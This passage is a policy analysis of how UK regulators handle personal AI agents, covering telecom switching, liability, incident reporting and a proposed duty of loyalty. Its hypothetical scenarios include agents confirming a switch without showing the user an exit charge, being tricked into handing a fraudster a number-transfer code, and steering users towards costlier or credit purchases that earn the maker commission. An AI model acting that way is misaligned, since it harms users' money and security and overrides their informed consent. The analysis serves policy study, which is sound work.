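Ofcom published its research on AI and telecoms customers on 25 September 2026. About 8% of UK adults already use AI to help manage their telecoms services (Hunt, 2026, *8% of UK Adults Already Using AI to Manage Telecoms Services*). That is far fewer than the 54% who told Ofcom earlier in the year that they used AI tools such as ChatGPT, and using AI to manage a service may only mean asking a chatbot about a bill. Comms Council UK, a trade body, told Ofcom that some customers also use outside AI assistants to explore deals.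 Providers do not control these assistants, but their answers can affect how customers see the providers' products.

Ofcom's *Exploring what impact the adoption of AI could have on the experience* (2026) concludes that the current rules give firms enough certainty to invest in AI responsibly. But Ofcom expects new problems in the near future, including with transparency, accountability and "meaningful customer consent".

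Consent may be difficult in broadband switching, for example. A home customer who wants to switch now contacts only the new provider. The old provider must tell the customer about any exit charge and the effect on other services, and the new provider needs the customer's express consent before it goes ahead.

Suppose a woman pays £42 a month and has five months left on her contract. Her agent finds a similar deal at £27. If she leaves now, she must pay an exit charge of £150. (The figures are invented.)

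| Over the next five months | Monthly bills | Exit charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays | £210 | £0 | £210 |
| She switches now | £135 | £150 | £285 |

She would do better to wait if a similar deal will still be available in five months. The old provider meets its duty by emailing her the £150 exit charge, but her agent may read the email, note that the new deal costs £15 a month less, and confirm the switch. Both companies could then have records showing that they followed the rules, even though she never saw the charge. The new provider could reduce this risk by asking her to confirm the switch herself, with the exit charge on the same screen. She could use the usual 14-day right to cancel, but her old service may already have ended.

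Complaints are an easier job for an agent. If an agent emails a complaint from the customer's own account, the provider should treat it like any other complaint. A customer whose complaint is still unresolved after six weeks can take it to an independent dispute scheme for free, and an agent is much less likely than a busy person to forget the date.

Cancelling is harder because the provider needs to know that the request is genuine. Like a bank, it should not discuss someone's account with software that merely claims to act for them. But Ofcom's rules forbid providers from using cancellation procedures that deter people from switching. Asking the customer to confirm by text message seems fair, but making them wait half an hour on the phone because an agent sent the request would be much harder to defend.

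A mobile customer can text a short number to get a code, called a PAC, that lets them move their phone number to a new network. An agent that can send and read texts could request the code and pass it on when the customer wants to switch. But a fraudster who tricks the agent into handing over the code may be able to move the number to their own phone and receive the security codes that banks send to it. Agents should therefore treat a PAC like a password and ask the customer before sharing it.

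Providers are also developing their own agents. In June Ofcom said that customer-service agents that can issue refunds or cancel orders were at the pilot stage, and that it expected them to spread soon. A customer's agent may then spend much of its time negotiating with the provider's agent. The consumer group Which? warned Ofcom that providers that rely more on chatbots may cut human staff, which would hurt vulnerable customers and people who are not confident with technology. Those customers are also among the least likely to have an agent to negotiate for them.

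## Whether existing law and early talks are enough

Ofcom may soon gain powers over more chatbots, but the regulators do not appear to have asked ministers for any new law on personal agents. They are relying on the laws they already enforce, and on a way of working that the Muse launch illustrates:

1. The company talks to the regulators before launch.
2. It changes the product or its terms in response.
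3. The regulators watch how the product works in use.
4. If it harms people or breaks the law, they use their powers.

Meta changed its terms before the launch and agreed to let the ICO monitor Muse afterwards. No regulator has yet announced that it is using its powers over Muse.

Most of the laws involved regulate what a company does, whatever technology it uses. A false price is misleading whether a person or an AI agent quotes it. Parliament therefore doesn't need to define an agent, which would be difficult. UK Finance's *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025), the banking trade body's response to the DRCF's call for views, criticises the lack of an agreed definition.

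The regulators also have good reason to insist that an agent's autonomy does not reduce a company's responsibility. If companies were less liable when their agents acted alone, they could reduce their liability by removing the approval prompt.

### What firms told the regulators

The call for views closed on 6 November 2025. The DRCF also held a webinar, policy sessions and two roundtables, and in April 2026 it published what it had learned from firms. Kate Jones, its chief executive, said one problem was that "agents operate at machine pace while assurance runs at human speed". The DRCF suggested that companies could release new abilities in stages and monitor them in real time.

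Firms mostly wanted the regulators to coordinate. They asked for common standards across everything a user does with an agent, so that booking a holiday with travel insurance would not fall under several unconnected sets of rules. They also wanted British requirements to fit with those abroad.

They thought a company's duties should depend on how much its agent does alone and how much harm it could do where it is used. The company would then have heavier duties for an agent that buys a train ticket than for one that only suggests a train, and heavier duties still for one that moves someone's pension.

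This seems right in principle, but an agent's autonomy depends partly on its settings. If an update let Muse buy things without asking first, Meta's duties would change, so Meta would have to keep checking which ones applied.

UK Finance, which represents about 300 firms, warned against issuing guidance on agents too early, let alone new rules. It preferred talks between firms and regulators about how existing rules apply. But it also called liability a key area of uncertainty, said firms did not know how much human oversight regulators expected, and saw merit in changing some payment regulations.

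These positions conflict less than they seem to. Rules written in late 2025 would have covered products that few people had used, and might have bound banks for years. Banks also have an interest in the outcome, because they want technology companies to bear more of the losses that agents cause. But the argument that it was too early for guidance had become much weaker by the time Muse reached the UK a year later.

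### When several companies share a mistake

Suppose a user asks an agent for a refundable hotel room, and it books a non-refundable one for £180. Perhaps the model misread the hotel's website, where the cancellation terms were hard to find. The agent's maker left those terms off the approval prompt, and the bank paid as instructed, so each company can blame another.

The regulators answer that several companies can be responsible at once. The user does not need to know which company made the first mistake, as long as one of them clearly owes the user something. The user could complain to the agent's maker under their contract, or to the hotel if its website misled them. The maker could then try to recover the money from the company that supplied the model.

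This works less well when one company is much more powerful than the others. UK Finance says banks may struggle to influence big technology firms through contracts, and that suppliers may not give banks enough documentation to check the suppliers' products. It suggests that regulators set out what suppliers should provide.

The model's developer is usually the company furthest from the user. It may have no contract with them and fewer data protection duties. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants due diligence duties for developers as well as deployers. Duties on developers could be valuable when a fault lies in the model itself, because every agent built on the model may share it.

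Firms suggested to the DRCF that liability should be tiered, with a clear "issuer of record". This presumably means one named company that is responsible for the agent, so the user with the £180 room would know where to complain.

Muse is a fairly easy case because Meta makes both the model and the agent. The problem is worse for agents that run on another company's model, and more serious for compensation than for enforcement. Regulators will usually be able to find a company that has broken a rule, but existing law is unclear about who should pay when a fake shop fools a carefully made agent.

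### Monitoring that depends on consent

Meta's monitoring scheme is voluntary, so the ICO presumably could not fine Meta just for leaving it, though it can fine a company that ignores a formal demand for information.

The ICO would still have that power if Meta withdrew, so for Muse the scheme is probably better than waiting until the ICO has grounds to investigate.

Voluntary early talks are a weaker basis for supervising the whole market. Some companies may refuse to join, and those that volunteer are probably not the ones that most need supervision. The regulators had already told ministers that some firms were slow to talk to them.

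A legal duty to report incidents would help. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), proposes one for the United States. Companies would have to report unauthorised actions, financial damage and serious departures from a user's instructions, with deadlines that depend on the incident's severity.

UK companies must already report many personal data breaches, but an agent that buys twenty concert tickets instead of two has not necessarily leaked personal data. A duty to report agents' mistakes would need a threshold, or the regulators would receive thousands of reports of minor errors, such as ordering the wrong size of shoe. A company that keeps good logs should be able to comply at little extra cost.

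### Launching before the guidance is ready

Muse launched the same day the FCA published its expectations, and before the ICO had finished its guidance on automated decisions, which the DRCF had expected in the summer. A company that wanted to read all the guidance before launching would probably have had to wait until 2027.

The regulators can reply that guidance only explains existing duties. They may also write better guidance once they have seen how people use real agents. The CMA's guidance had been available since March.

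But the delay favours the largest companies, and this should worry the CMA in particular. Meta has a large legal team and spent weeks discussing its product with regulators, while a start-up with six employees has to work from whatever is on the regulators' websites. The delay may also make the regulators reluctant to impose a large fine for breaking a duty they have not yet explained in detail.

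The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems before they go on sale, whereas UK regulators mostly enforce the law after something has gone wrong. But it is not clear that the EU's approach would have dealt with Muse any sooner. The Act classifies systems as high-risk by their intended use, and Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that such categories can miss harms like an agent favouring products that earn its maker a commission. A European Parliament committee also voted in March 2026 to delay the high-risk deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028.

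The DRCF's March paper describes a scenario called "just good enough to be everywhere", in which millions of people use agents that are still unreliable. Enforcement after the event works worst here, because one fault could affect very many people before a regulator finishes investigating it.

### Four regulators, four decisions to act

Suppose an agent works out from someone's emails that they are short of money, then steers them towards buying a £600 sofa on credit from a shop that pays the agent's maker commission. The ICO would be concerned about the inference, the CMA about the commission and the FCA about the loan. Each might decide it had more urgent cases, even though the three problems together are worse than any one of them. The DRCF could not order any of them to investigate.

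Some parliamentarians want a new regulator to solve this. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, calls for a single AI regulator with "the teeth to ensure enforcement". Lord Harper, a Conservative peer and former minister, opposes a single regulator. In a June debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), he argued that existing regulators should apply common principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation.

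A single AI regulator would still leave overlaps. It would have to agree with the FCA on who should deal with the sofa loan, and it would need time to build the expertise that the FCA already has. But the present arrangement involves many regulators outside the DRCF. Computer Weekly reported in February 2026 that at least 13 UK regulators have AI-related responsibilities, and that they need closer cooperation and more funding.

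An easier improvement would be for the four regulators to name a lead for each case that falls within more than one remit, and to publish how they choose the lead. They could probably do this without legislation. They cooperated smoothly on the day Muse launched, when each had something to say within its own remit. They have not yet shown how they would handle a case in which an agent causes serious harm and they disagree about the remedy.

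### Ministers and the AI bill

The DRCF's web page for the joint letter includes no reply from any of the four ministers. The letter was an update, so it may not have required one. Ministers have said more about AI law in general, mostly in response to Parliament.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from several parties, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. The report lists uncertain liability and fragmented regulation among the problems with existing protections. The committee made 20 recommendations and called for a bill that would cover AI from development to use.

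On 23 September Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told the chair of the Commons business committee that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This did not commit the government to any intervention.

The government had two months to answer the human rights committee and replied on 20 November, four days after the joint letter. It emphasised the continuing role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This is close to the regulators' position on personal agents.

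Ten days later, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of Commons committee chairs. Asked about a dedicated AI bill, he indicated that countries should agree on common principles before Britain legislates further. The government wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at its November 2027 summit. Burnham accepted that some safeguards might be needed sooner, but the government has set no timetable for a bill.

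Burnham was mainly worried about AI that could improve itself without human direction, and *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) does not mention personal agents. One of its four proposed guardrails is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. This would be a good principle for Muse too, but an international compact is unlikely to settle what a shopping agent must disclose about commission.

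The case for seeking international agreement first is reasonable for the most advanced AI systems, because their developers may move elsewhere if one country restricts them. It is weaker for agents that serve British consumers. A company that sells train tickets to people in Leeds has to follow UK consumer law wherever it is based, and ministers do not need the G20's agreement to change that law.

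Burnham also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would bring data centres and managed IT providers under tougher security rules and require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. This could make some of the systems behind agents safer, but Burnham acknowledged that the bill does not fully address the wider challenges of AI. New rules for agents may well come piecemeal instead, through the Treasury's payments review, the FCA's response to the Mills Review and Ofcom's new powers.

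### Agents that use public services

None of this answers Loosemore's complaint that the government has no published position on agents that deal with public services for citizens. Loosemore argues that the rules for public services should not simply follow those that develop for shopping. Everyone depends on public services, mistakes can be very serious, and correcting them is not like getting a refund.

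Suppose a self-employed man lets an agent report his monthly earnings for Universal Credit, and it enters £900 instead of £1,900. The benefit normally falls by 55p for each extra £1 earned above any allowance, so he could receive £550 too much. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) can recover an overpayment even if he made an honest mistake. He has no 14-day right to cancel, and he can't ask a card company for a refund or switch to another department.

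Agents could also help people who struggle with forms to claim support they would otherwise miss. If departments block every agent, those people will either lose that help or share their passwords and let an agent pretend to be them.

Departments have reason to be cautious because, like banks, they may not be able to tell a citizen's agent from an attacker. Burnham said that AI tools appeared to have enabled a recent attack on the DWP, and ordered a review of every department's cyber defences.

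Genasci Smith and colleagues suggest giving agents digital credentials that show who the user is, which company controls the agent and what the user has authorised. The government could probably adopt something similar for its own websites without an AI bill. It could start with low-risk tasks, such as checking an appointment date, and require citizens to confirm anything that affects a payment.

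### A duty of loyalty

The Stanford brief's main proposal is that the companies that develop and supply agents should have a legal duty to act in their users' best interests. Lawyers call someone with this kind of duty a fiduciary. A solicitor, for example, must not secretly take a commission for sending a client to a particular surveyor. The duty would fall on companies because software has no legal personality and no money to pay a claim.

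The brief is about American law, but its four main obligations can be compared with what UK law already requires:

| Proposed obligation | UK law now | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent | Hiding a commission that affects a purchase is probably a misleading omission | A clearer rule, but not a very different one |
| Do not steer users to the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm their interests | Steering is generally lawful if it misleads nobody and is not otherwise unfair | A limit that applies even after disclosure |
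| Use data only to carry out the user's instructions, unless they give informed consent to something else | Companies can sometimes use data without consent, on other legal grounds | Training on users' conversations would need their consent |
| Get consent before certain high-stakes actions | Banks must usually authenticate payments, and significant automated decisions carry safeguards | A broader rule that could cover cancelling someone's insurance |

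The ban on steering would make the biggest difference. In the earlier example of two equally good dehumidifiers, the agent picked a £340 model over a £310 one because the sale of the first earned the agent's maker a £17 commission. Under current law, the maker may avoid liability if it clearly discloses the commission. A loyal agent would have to recommend the £310 model, or at least show it.

British courts are unlikely to create this duty by themselves. In August 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in three car finance cases that dealers who arranged loans owed their customers no duty of loyalty, because the dealers were pursuing their own commercial interests. A company that advertises an agent as working only for its user might find it harder than a car dealer to deny the duty, but relying on that argument would be risky for consumers. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the United States would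 also need legislation or regulation to impose the duty.

Loyalty would not solve every problem with agents. A perfectly loyal agent can still send £900 to a fake shop, or choose the wrong headphones because they were in the top row, a mistake that benefits nobody. Preventing these failures requires competence and security, which are matters of care.

The duty would also have drawbacks. "Best interests" is hard to define when only the user knows how much a quieter dehumidifier matters to them. Makers who feared lawsuits over such choices might make their agents less convenient by showing long lists of options or asking for confirmation at every step.

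Some agents that are now free might start charging users. A ban on steering would still allow commissions, but makers would find it harder to profit from shops that pay higher rates. They would have reason to charge every shop the same fee or to rely on subscriptions. A company like Meta could manage this change more easily than a start-up that depends on a few well-paying partners.

Genasci Smith and colleagues try to limit these burdens by applying the duty only when an agent acts with authority its user has delegated, and by starting with sectors such as healthcare and finance. In the UK, a loyalty duty confined to finance would add the least protection, because the Consumer Duty already requires financial firms to deliver good outcomes. A loyalty duty would have more effect in shopping and travel, where consumers are less protected, but it would also be more burdensome there because agents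 make so many small choices.

Enforcement would be difficult in either case. Users would rarely notice that an agent had been disloyal, and few would sue over £30. The brief therefore says that private lawsuits would not be enough. A British version would need a regulator, probably the CMA, with access to the agents' records and enough staff to test how the agents choose products.

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, has gone further with a similar idea than any other American politician. His draft AI AGENT Act, released in June 2026, would require agent providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. It would also prohibit agents from benefiting the provider at the user's expense. This is narrower than a duty to act in the user's best interests, but it would cover the case of the £340 dehumidifier.

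The draft would also require the US standards agency to develop credentials that users can revoke or set to expire. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that nothing requires registered companies to use the resulting standard, and they would make compliance a condition of registration. The Information, which saw the draft before its release, reported that the bill was also a response to concerns that platforms such as Google and Meta could throttle other companies' agents. Such a response would address a competition problem that a duty of loyalty does not cover.

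The bill was still a discussion draft in August. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its supporters will probably have to start again in the next one.

Britain could try something smaller than either American proposal. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act already lists commercial practices that are always unfair, and ministers could add the practice of steering a user towards a worse deal because it pays the agent's maker more. They could probably do this by regulations, without waiting for an AI bill, though someone would still have to define a "worse deal".
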